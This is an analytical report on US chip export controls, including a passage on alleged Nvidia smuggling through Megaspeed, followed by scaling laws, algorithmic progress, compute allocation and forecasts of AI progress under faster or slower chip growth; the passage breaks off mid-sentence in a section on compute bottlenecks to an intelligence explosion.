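On 8 December, US prosecutors made their first formal accusation involving Megaspeed. They charged Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics business, with conspiring to send servers with Nvidia chips to China for Megaspeed and its customers, some with ties to the Chinese military (Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) adds that one of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for missile and radar systems. Prosecutors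 say the defendants showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had left for China.

No court has ruled on these allegations. Shao is believed to be in China. The two other defendants both had ties to the server maker Super Micro; one has pleaded not guilty and the other is a fugitive. But Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that a broker charged earlier in the same case pleaded guilty in October, which supports at least part of the allegations. The case originally concerned $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology, or about 50,000 to 60,000 GPUs at the prices used above.

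Megaspeed says its business is legitimate and lawful. The indictment doesn't accuse Nvidia, Jensen Huang or Alice Huang of a crime, and the US attorney general has said there is no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. He told senators that Nvidia had found no sign that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and that such leaks probably came from a "customer's customer's customer".

Megaspeed's internal records suggest a much larger business than the criminal case does. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they list $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, including deals with an Alibaba subsidiary. That could mean around 300,000 GPUs, but they can't all be counted as smuggled. Some of the hardware may not have been delivered, the records may count the same machine when Megaspeed bought it and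 again when it sold it, and the servers may have stayed in Southeast Asia for Chinese customers to rent.

### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese developers have coped well with export controls, judging by their models. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Many are open-weight models that American companies also use. In November Z.AI, one of the leading Chinese developers, released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

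DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow links supports some people's view that scarcity made Chinese engineers more inventive. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too, on far more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The record up to 2026 is also a poor test of strict controls, because Chinese developers could rent the chips they couldn't import. They also used distillation, which means training a model on a more capable model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as tactics Chinese companies had long relied on, and both became much harder in 2026.

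Early signs point to a slowdown. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI had planned to release a larger model, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later.

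This evidence comes from unnamed people and is mostly about what the companies expect. Moonshot's estimate is for the worst case, and the company may keep some access through licences or data centres below the threshold. Z.AI's delay so far is partly due to better safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic, so chips don't explain all of it. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap with competitors at up to nine months. That would be a fairly modest effect compared with an average of seven months.

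### Do they help American buyers, or Huawei?

CNAS argues that every chip exported to China is one fewer for companies in the United States and allied countries. In March 2026, when H200 sales to China stalled, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin chips for customers such as OpenAI and Google.

The trade-off can be large for memory. A Rubin chip has about twice as much HBM as an H200, and its newer type takes more wafer area per gigabyte. By the earlier estimates of wafer use, the memory wafers for 100,000 H200s could supply about 37,000 Rubin chips, which have more than three times the computing power of those H200s. Freeing up that memory would not be enough to make the Rubin chips, because they also need 3-nanometre wafers, while the H200 uses an older process. If a glut replaced the shortage, exports to China would no longer take supply from American buyers.

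Nvidia argues that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Jensen Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to write software for Huawei's, which could gradually weaken the advantage CUDA gives Nvidia worldwide. Nvidia could also have spent the lost revenue on research.

There is some evidence for this. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was 44 times as high as a year earlier, and an industry with more customers can afford more engineers. But for now, Chinese chipmakers seem to be limited more by shortages of dies and memory than by a lack of customers. If they can sell everything they make, letting Nvidia back in would give China more computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing would also probably keep protecting its own companies, as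 it did when the H20 and the H200 were for sale.

Beijing says the American measures threaten global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, July 2026). Its wish to be independent is easy to understand, because in four years Washington has allowed and then banned the H800, and allowed the H20, blocked it, and allowed it again for a share of the revenue. A Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips would be taking a serious risk, even if it had no connection with the military.

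The controls on chipmaking machines may matter most in the long run, because they limit how fast Huawei's suppliers can expand even with guaranteed customers. China's prototype EUV machine had not yet produced a working chip when Reuters reported on it in December 2025. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Until such a machine works in a factory, SMIC has to get more out of its older equipment, which the MATCH Act would make harder to buy and maintain.

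## How more computing power becomes more capable AI

Chinese developers have stayed within months of the best American models with about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, so the number of chips a country owns is a poor guide to how good its models are. More computing power makes a model better, but with steeply diminishing returns, and developers keep finding methods that need less of it. By the estimates below, better chips directly account for about a tenth to a sixth of the recent growth in what the largest training runs can achieve. Their indirect effect is probably larger, because developers also need chips to find and test better methods.

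### From chips to a training run

The amount of computation in a training run depends on four things:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach on average. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s each do about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $140 million. The same number of Rubin chips would finish the run in about a week with 16-bit numbers, or in less than two days with 8-bit numbers, if utilisation stayed the same.

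A developer that starts at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 by raising it, and many developers have lower utilisation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35% for Chinese companies training on H800s. At 15%, the run in the example would take 78 days.

Developers have also let their training runs go on for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. This can't continue for long, because better chips and methods arrive while a run is under way, and a developer planning a run of more than about nine months would usually do better to start later. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). After that,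 further growth in training compute will have to come from more chips or faster ones.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Epoch AI's largest figure for a training run is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers have published little about their training runs since 2024, so newer models may well have used more.

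### What scaling laws predict

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss measures how bad its predictions are. A loss of 1.94, for example, means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the amount of data should grow as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it experimented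 on small models and didn't count all of their parameters.

Hoffmann's team fitted this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for a model that is too small and for too little data. A second formula gives the cost:

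training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. The table shows the results of both formulas for Chinchilla and two imaginary successors, each with ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before.

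| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on the 100,000 H100s above | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 4 hours | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 6 × 10²⁵ | 17 days | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 4.7 years | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Every hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between a model's prediction error and the lowest error the scaling law allows. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found errors in the original fit, but with their corrected exponents the gap still shrinks by only slightly more than half. Data could also run short, since it isn't clear where a developer would find 140 trillion tokens of good text.

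### From lower loss to higher scores

Nobody buys a model for its loss, and a small improvement in loss can make a big difference to what the model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tries to measure ability directly by combining many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the formula that connects a model's ability to its score on a benchmark:

score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

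Here σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty scores 73%, one 20 points above scores 88%, and one 30 points above scores 95%. Progress on a benchmark therefore seems to slow as models approach a perfect score, even if their ability is rising as fast as ever. The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which is doubtful for models that are very good at mathematics but unreliable at other work.

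*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a 2.7-fold increase in training compute adds about 6.5 points on this index, which works out to 4.5 points for each doubling or 15 for each tenfold increase. To gain 15 points a year for three years from compute alone, a developer would have to go from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10²⁹. The first 15 points take an extra 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the last 15 take a hundred times as much. This is why steady progress has needed exponential growth in computing power.

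### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

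Since then, Epoch AI estimates, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In its April 2026 report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Ho and Berg, whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, estimated that the switch to reasoning was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute.

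Reasoning changes what developers need from their chips. In reinforcement learning, the model generates attempts by decoding, which leaves many arithmetic units idle. Denain and Wu therefore assume much lower utilisation for this stage than for pre-training. The formula 6 × N × D also underestimates the computation required, because it leaves out generating the attempts, including those the developer throws away. Outsiders can't make a table like the one above for reinforcement learning, because developers have published few scaling laws for it.

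Models can also use extra computation after training, by reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer uses about 100 times as much computation to generate its output as one that answers at once. A company with more chips can let its models reason for longer, or offer long reasoning to more users.

### How developers divide their chips

Extra chips can make AI more capable or more useful in four main ways: larger training runs, more experiments, more reasoning per answer, and more agents at work. Developers say little about how they divide their chips, but the available figures suggest that research gets at least half and final training runs get only a small share.

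Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also estimates, from press reports, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, which puts research and training at 60% of the total. That share seems to have been higher in the first half of 2026, when serving customers took less than a third of the computing bill in Anthropic's stock market filing.

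Denain and Wu estimated how much of the research spending went on the final runs that produced released models. They took total research spending from company documents, or from an earlier estimate in OpenAI's case. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they converted each model's training compute into chip-hours and multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

| | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
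|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is uncertain, because about 40% of its training estimate comes from one video model whose compute the company didn't disclose. The table measures spending, and experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computing operations than of the spending, because they keep chips less busy than a final run does.

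A company that follows the leaders should be able to skip many of their experiments by copying what worked. This probably helps explain how Chinese developers have managed with so few chips, although Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's.

AI agents are using a quickly growing share of research computing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents internally had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' agent use had recently been doubling about every month. Growth that fast can't last, but it means that a laboratory can now use more chips to expand its workforce as well as its experiments.

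The number of agents working elsewhere could also become very large. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) use projected shipments of HBM to calculate how many chips manufacturers can build and how many agents those chips could run. They conclude that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models of autumn 2026, or billions on cheaper ones. Slow data centre construction could delay this, and there may not be enough useful work for so many agents. Running more agents would let companies use a model for far more work, but it wouldn't make the model smarter.

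### Hardware, spending and algorithms

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach a given ability with less compute. If a method halves the compute needed, it's worth as much as doubling the number of chips. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition as good as a well-known 2012 model | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
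| Pre-training of language models, from historical results | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Pre-training of language models, from experiments | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Pre-training to the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2 | 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| All training methods (Whitfill and colleagues) | published 2025 | 3.5-fold |
| All training methods (Ho) | published 2026 | 10-fold |

The figure for image recognition comes from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which found a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Such measures start only once some model has reached a given ability, so they leave out the work that first made the ability possible. That work may matter more than later reductions in the computing power needed.

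The 2.8-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law that also allows for the year to results from hundreds of models. They attributed to better methods any improvement that model size and the amount of data couldn't explain. The last two rows include later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, which may be why they are higher. Cunningham and colleagues, who list both, warn that the estimates of training compute behind such figures have been uncertain since 2024.

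These figures give a rough estimate of how much spending, chips and algorithms each contribute to AI progress. The cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and chips' performance per dollar has grown 49% a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the fivefold growth in training compute. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the combined effect is like having about 15 times as much compute each year. Because the factors multiply, the fairest comparison is the number of doublings each adds per year, which is 0.6 for chips, 1.8 for spending and 1.6 for algorithms. The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster algorithmic progress.

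| If algorithmic progress is | Share from better chips | Share from higher spending | Share from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold a year | 17% | 52% | 31% |
| 3-fold a year | 15% | 46% | 40% |
| 10-fold a year | 10% | 32% | 58% |

In each case, better chips contribute the least. But developers might have spent less on chips if the chips had improved more slowly, so part of the contribution attributed to spending is probably due to better hardware.

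At the estimated 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase, a 15-fold yearly gain should have raised the Epoch Capabilities Index by almost 18 points a year, but it rose by 14 with reasoning models and 6 without them. This may be because recent training runs grew by less than the long-run trend, or because part of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms comes from larger scale.

### Do better algorithms need more chips?

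Most of the estimates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining small models with older methods. First they changed one part of a transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements cut compute by less than a factor of two. The separate savings multiply to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements saved only 7.9-fold, because several of them partly do the same job.

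Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023, they estimate that transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that balancing model size and data as Hoffmann's team recommended reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. All the other improvements they studied contributed a combined factor of only 2.6. The total saving is about 3,400-fold at the frontier, but less than 100-fold for small runs.

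On these figures, a developer that kept training small models from 2012 to 2023 would have gained only about 1.5-fold a year from better algorithms. Much of the seemingly steady progress from new ideas would have come from just two ideas, whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. A slowdown in chips would then slow algorithmic progress too. Researchers might also miss some good ideas, because a method that works well only at large scale can look useless in a small experiment.

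The 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation, though, so a small error in the trend would change it a lot. The models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters, and the runs of 2023 used more than a million times as much compute as the smallest runs in the fit. Gundlach and colleagues also didn't test better training data, and their study ends before reasoning models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used historical results and reached the opposite conclusion, that changes in how steeply loss falls with scale had been negligible. But its data come from models that differ in many ways at once, so even small controlled experiments are probably a better guide on this point.

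Algorithmic progress also depends on chips because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, while algorithmic progress has also been about threefold a year. If computing power for experiments had grown more slowly, additional researchers might have made up for some of the loss, but how much is unknown. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other, but their results were inconclusive.

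### Why a given ability gets cheaper so fast

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The paper tracks the lowest cost of reaching each score over three years on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In early 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

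How fast costs fall depends on the test and on how new the ability is. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The cost of reaching a given score fell at a rate of 75-fold a year right after a model first reached it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, and estimates in the earlier studies it reviews range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold.

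A 49% gain in chips' performance per dollar over a year would cut a cost of $13 to $8.72, but the cost actually fell to $1. Measured in doublings, as before, chips account for about 16% of the decline. The rest comes from smaller models, better training, more efficient serving software and lower profit margins.

Chips probably contributed more to the decline in costs than their peak speed suggests. Agent work per H100-equivalent grew 1.8-fold a year, as calculated earlier from Epoch AI's estimates. If better hardware caused all of that gain, chips could have cut costs by 1.49 × 1.8, or about 2.7-fold a year, which would be nearly 40% of the decline. Software probably caused some of the gain, so the true share is likely between that figure and the share based on peak speed alone.

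Prices can also fall without any change in technology. A company can charge extra while it's the only one with a new ability, then cut the price when rivals catch up. Investors' money may also let some companies sell below cost. Real work is harder to price than a benchmark question because it may include failed attempts and a person's time to check the result, so the price of finished work has probably fallen more slowly than the price of answering benchmark questions.

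Large training runs remain just as important when costs fall. Developers often make small, cheap models by distilling large ones, so the fall in price partly depends on someone first paying for the large model. Developers also tend to spend what they save on harder problems.

### Why correlation doesn't settle the cause

Models with more training compute are generally more capable, but this doesn't prove that compute caused all of the difference. Compute has grown about fivefold a year, while methods, data and researchers' skills have also improved. Suppose a year's progress is 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute was responsible for all of it, a tenfold increase in compute is worth 20 points. If better methods were responsible for half, it's worth only 10. As long as compute and methods have both improved steadily, the two explanations fit historical data equally well, but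 under the second, a chip shortage would reduce capabilities by only half as many points.

Better models also lead to more computing power, because a company with a good model earns more and can buy more chips. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. The extra chips were part of the reason its models improved so much, but it could afford them only because customers wanted the models. Developers also test new methods in small runs and use the best ones in their largest runs, so large models tend to have better methods as well as more compute. Whitfill argues that correcting for such biases could cut the estimated algorithmic progress from 2012 to 2023 by about a factor of ten.

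Scaling-law experiments avoid most of these problems because the same team trains models of different sizes with the same method. They are strong evidence that more compute lowers loss, but they can't show how much faster the whole industry would progress with more chips, because they leave out the research that chips make possible. To measure that, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of computing power and staff. Because that experiment would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the chips, twice the researchers, or both.

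## What forecasts expect if chip progress speeds up or slows down

Small differences in the yearly growth of computing power add up to years of delay:

years for a hundredfold increase = log(100) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A hundredfold increase in training compute takes 3.9 years at 3.3-fold growth a year, 5.0 years at 2.5-fold growth (the recent rate for chip sales), and 6.6 years at twofold growth. If each tenfold increase adds 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, as estimated earlier, extra training compute would add about 8 points a year at 3.3-fold growth and 4.5 at twofold growth.

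That calculation leaves out better training methods, which developers also need chips to find, so slower chip progress would probably slow AI progress more than these figures suggest.

### Longer tasks at a slower pace

METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time. It defines length as the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen to it if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two parts:

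time horizon = F(algorithmic efficiency × training compute)

yearly gain in efficiency ∝ efficiency^(1−β) × (compute for experiments)^λ

F is an unknown function, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. In this model, algorithmic efficiency soon grows at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute for experiments, so both inputs to the time horizon depend on compute. Since the time horizon and compute have both grown exponentially at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that their growth rates are proportional. If compute takes twice as long to double, so does the time horizon.

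OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. If the two rates continued to match, the time horizon would double every 9 months if compute grew 2.5-fold a year, and every 12 months if compute grew twofold a year. Progressing from tasks that take one working day to tasks that take one working month would take 2.6 years at the old pace, 3.3 years with 2.5-fold growth and 4.4 years with twofold growth.

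Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. They expect models to complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, they expect a delay of seven years. This delay is longer because models would be further from the 80% milestone when spending growth slows.

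The researchers checked the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but were trained with the same methods. One common slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within the families, or 95% after a correction for models trained on too little data for their size. This evidence is encouraging but limited. The gains from compute also seemed to level off slightly for the largest models.

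The forecast's most doubtful assumption is that only experiments limit algorithmic progress. If the supply of researchers also limits it, and companies keep hiring or use AI as researchers, the delay would be shorter. Recent history also fits the model poorly. Growth in chip sales slowed after 2023, yet progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up when reasoning models arrived. This is an imperfect test, because the leading developers' own computing power grew faster than chip sales. Still, one new method seems to have outweighed a moderate slowdown for at least two years.

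### Projections to 2030 and beyond

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. Such a run would be as large a jump in compute from GPT-4 as GPT-4 was from GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text. It would also use 400 times as much compute as the training run for Grok 4, released in July 2025. Developers would reach that scale by the end of 2030 if they increased training compute about threefold a year, in early 2032 at 2.5-fold growth, and in early 2034 at twofold growth.

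A feasible run still needs someone to pay for it, and investors may hesitate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that they would increase spending in steps and wait to see the returns before paying for the next one. Larger steps also take longer to build:

| What the developer has to arrange | Investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
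| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip plant | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer delays to push that back to around 2035.

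The 2035 date depends heavily on how the delays add up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so one extra year for each would move the date only to about 2032. Epoch AI gets the later date by assuming that delays accumulate. Some companies have also built much faster than the table suggests. xAI, for example, finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

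The forecast slowdown hadn't appeared in developers' spending by late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that spending on compute was growing about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, and that the computing power of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that hyperscalers' investment also still matched Epoch AI's earlier projection. But the longest delays in the table apply to projects larger than any developer had finished by then, so the forecast could still prove right later in the decade.

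### From a new chip to a new model

Even a much better chip takes a long time to lead to a better model. Packaging, assembly and installation take roughly seven to ten months after the foundry has made the dies. Engineers also have to adapt their software and find faults that appear only when thousands of chips work together. Training then takes months, and the developer has to test the model before releasing it.

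The H100 gives an idea of the total delay between a chip's first sales and the release of the largest models trained on it. Nvidia began selling the H100 in volume in late 2022, but developers didn't train Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100s until 2024, according to the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. Both models came out in February 2025, more than two years after the first sales. If Rubin follows the same pattern, the largest models trained on it will appear around the end of 2028.

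Customers benefit sooner when companies use new chips to run existing models, because that needs no new training run. A slowdown in chip design in 2027 would therefore affect the price and speed of AI services first, and its full effect on the largest models might not show until 2029.

### What a shortage does first

An AI developer that runs short of chips can limit customers' use, raise prices, do less research, train smaller models or offer a worse product, according to CNAS. In spring 2026, Anthropic chose to limit use at busy times. Software developers saw such limits, and blocks on third-party tools, as signs of a "compute crunch", according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

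Epoch AI tried to measure how close the world was to such a crunch. It calculated how many tokens Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, could produce on the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. It then corrected the calculation using 111 test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth.

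| Tokens in each prompt | Output tokens per second, all chips together |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

To estimate demand, Epoch AI imagined that all the software engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily as staff at Apple or Meta. They would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. The chips could easily supply this if prompts were short, but might supply far too little with the long prompts that coding agents often need.

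Epoch AI also estimated that capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and the number of tokens processed about tenfold. At those rates, demand triples each year relative to capacity, so a fivefold surplus would disappear in about 18 months. The demand figure is a weak measure, though, because a token from a tiny model counts the same as one from a huge model.

Epoch AI expected the price of using large models to rise and everyday users to move to smaller models, which would soon be as good as the large models then available. By autumn the evidence was mixed. Anthropic had cut some prices, even though it was paying high rates for computing power rented at short notice. Competition may have kept it from passing the cost of the shortage on to customers.

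Research can lose computing power even while a company's total grows. Suppose a developer has 100 units, with 60 for research and 40 for customers. If the total grows to 150 and customers need 80, research gets 70, only 17% more than before. If customers need 120, research gets 30, half of what it had. Customers would notice nothing at first, but later models would probably improve more slowly.

University researchers are in a weaker position because they can't outbid companies. CNAS reports that a US programme to give them access to computing power received $30 million for the year, while hyperscalers planned to invest about $690 billion.

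### How AI can improve its own chip supply

AI can add to the supply of computing power by making software run better on existing chips, helping to design better chips, and earning money to build more factories. Software improvements can take effect within days, while a new chip takes more than a year and a new factory takes several years.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives an early example of the software gains. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and test programs, cut the training time of a language model by 1%. This equals about three days of progress if algorithms improve threefold a year. Google also said in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had freed 0.7% of its computing resources by finding a better way to schedule work in its data centres. A 0.7% saving across the 5 million H100-equivalents Google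 owned at the end of that year would be like adding 35,000 H100s.

AI's contribution to research has grown since then, though it's hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In one of the company's tests, its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. The quality of research decisions is closer to what limits progress than the amount of code, which doesn't necessarily speed up research.

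The best-known AI system for chip design is Google's AlphaChip, which arranges large blocks of memory on a die so that the wires between components are short and don't crowd each other. In 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that the system, trained by reinforcement learning, could do this in under six hours, as well as or better than human experts. Google says it has used AlphaChip in every TPU generation since 2020. For three of those generations, Google reported wires about 3 to 6% shorter than in its engineers' layouts.

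Other chip designers disputed the results. In 2023, a group led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques and commercial software often did better. Igor Markov of the design software company Synopsys argued that the paper left out important details and compared the system with weak alternatives. Google's team replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier layouts and had used far less computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand with an addendum.

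Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the system helps its engineers. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best commercial software, because outsiders can't run both on Google's designs. Layout is also only one part of chip design, and shortening wires by a few per cent won't double a chip's speed.

Language models can now help with other parts of chip design. Google said AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, a change Google planned to use in a future TPU. In October 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's models had found ways to make parts of its chip much smaller. He said human designers could have found the same improvements but might have needed another month.

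If AI cut the gap between Nvidia's new designs from seven quarters to five, and each design were still as big an improvement as before, performance per dollar would rise about 74% a year instead of 49%. With the same growth in spending, training compute would grow 6.1-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, which would add about one point a year to growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If performance per dollar stopped improving, training compute would grow only 3.5-fold a year, and the index would rise about 2.6 points a year less. The index has recently risen by 14 points a year, so neither change would directly transform the pace of progress. Both effects could be larger, because chip progress also affects AI experiments.

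AI helps build factories mainly by earning money to buy chips. Cunningham and colleagues say this is clearly happening already at individual AI companies. Robots and AI planning might also shorten construction, but there is little evidence yet of how much.

### Could AI research accelerate without more chips?

Some researchers expect AI that can do AI research to start a "software intelligence explosion". Better AI would find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, and progress would keep accelerating without any new hardware. Sceptics answer that researchers have to test ideas in experiments, which need chips. They argue that once AI has planned the experiments as well as possible, more AI researchers wouldn't speed up progress, because they would have to wait for the same chips.

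Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard formula, with today's level of each input set to 1:

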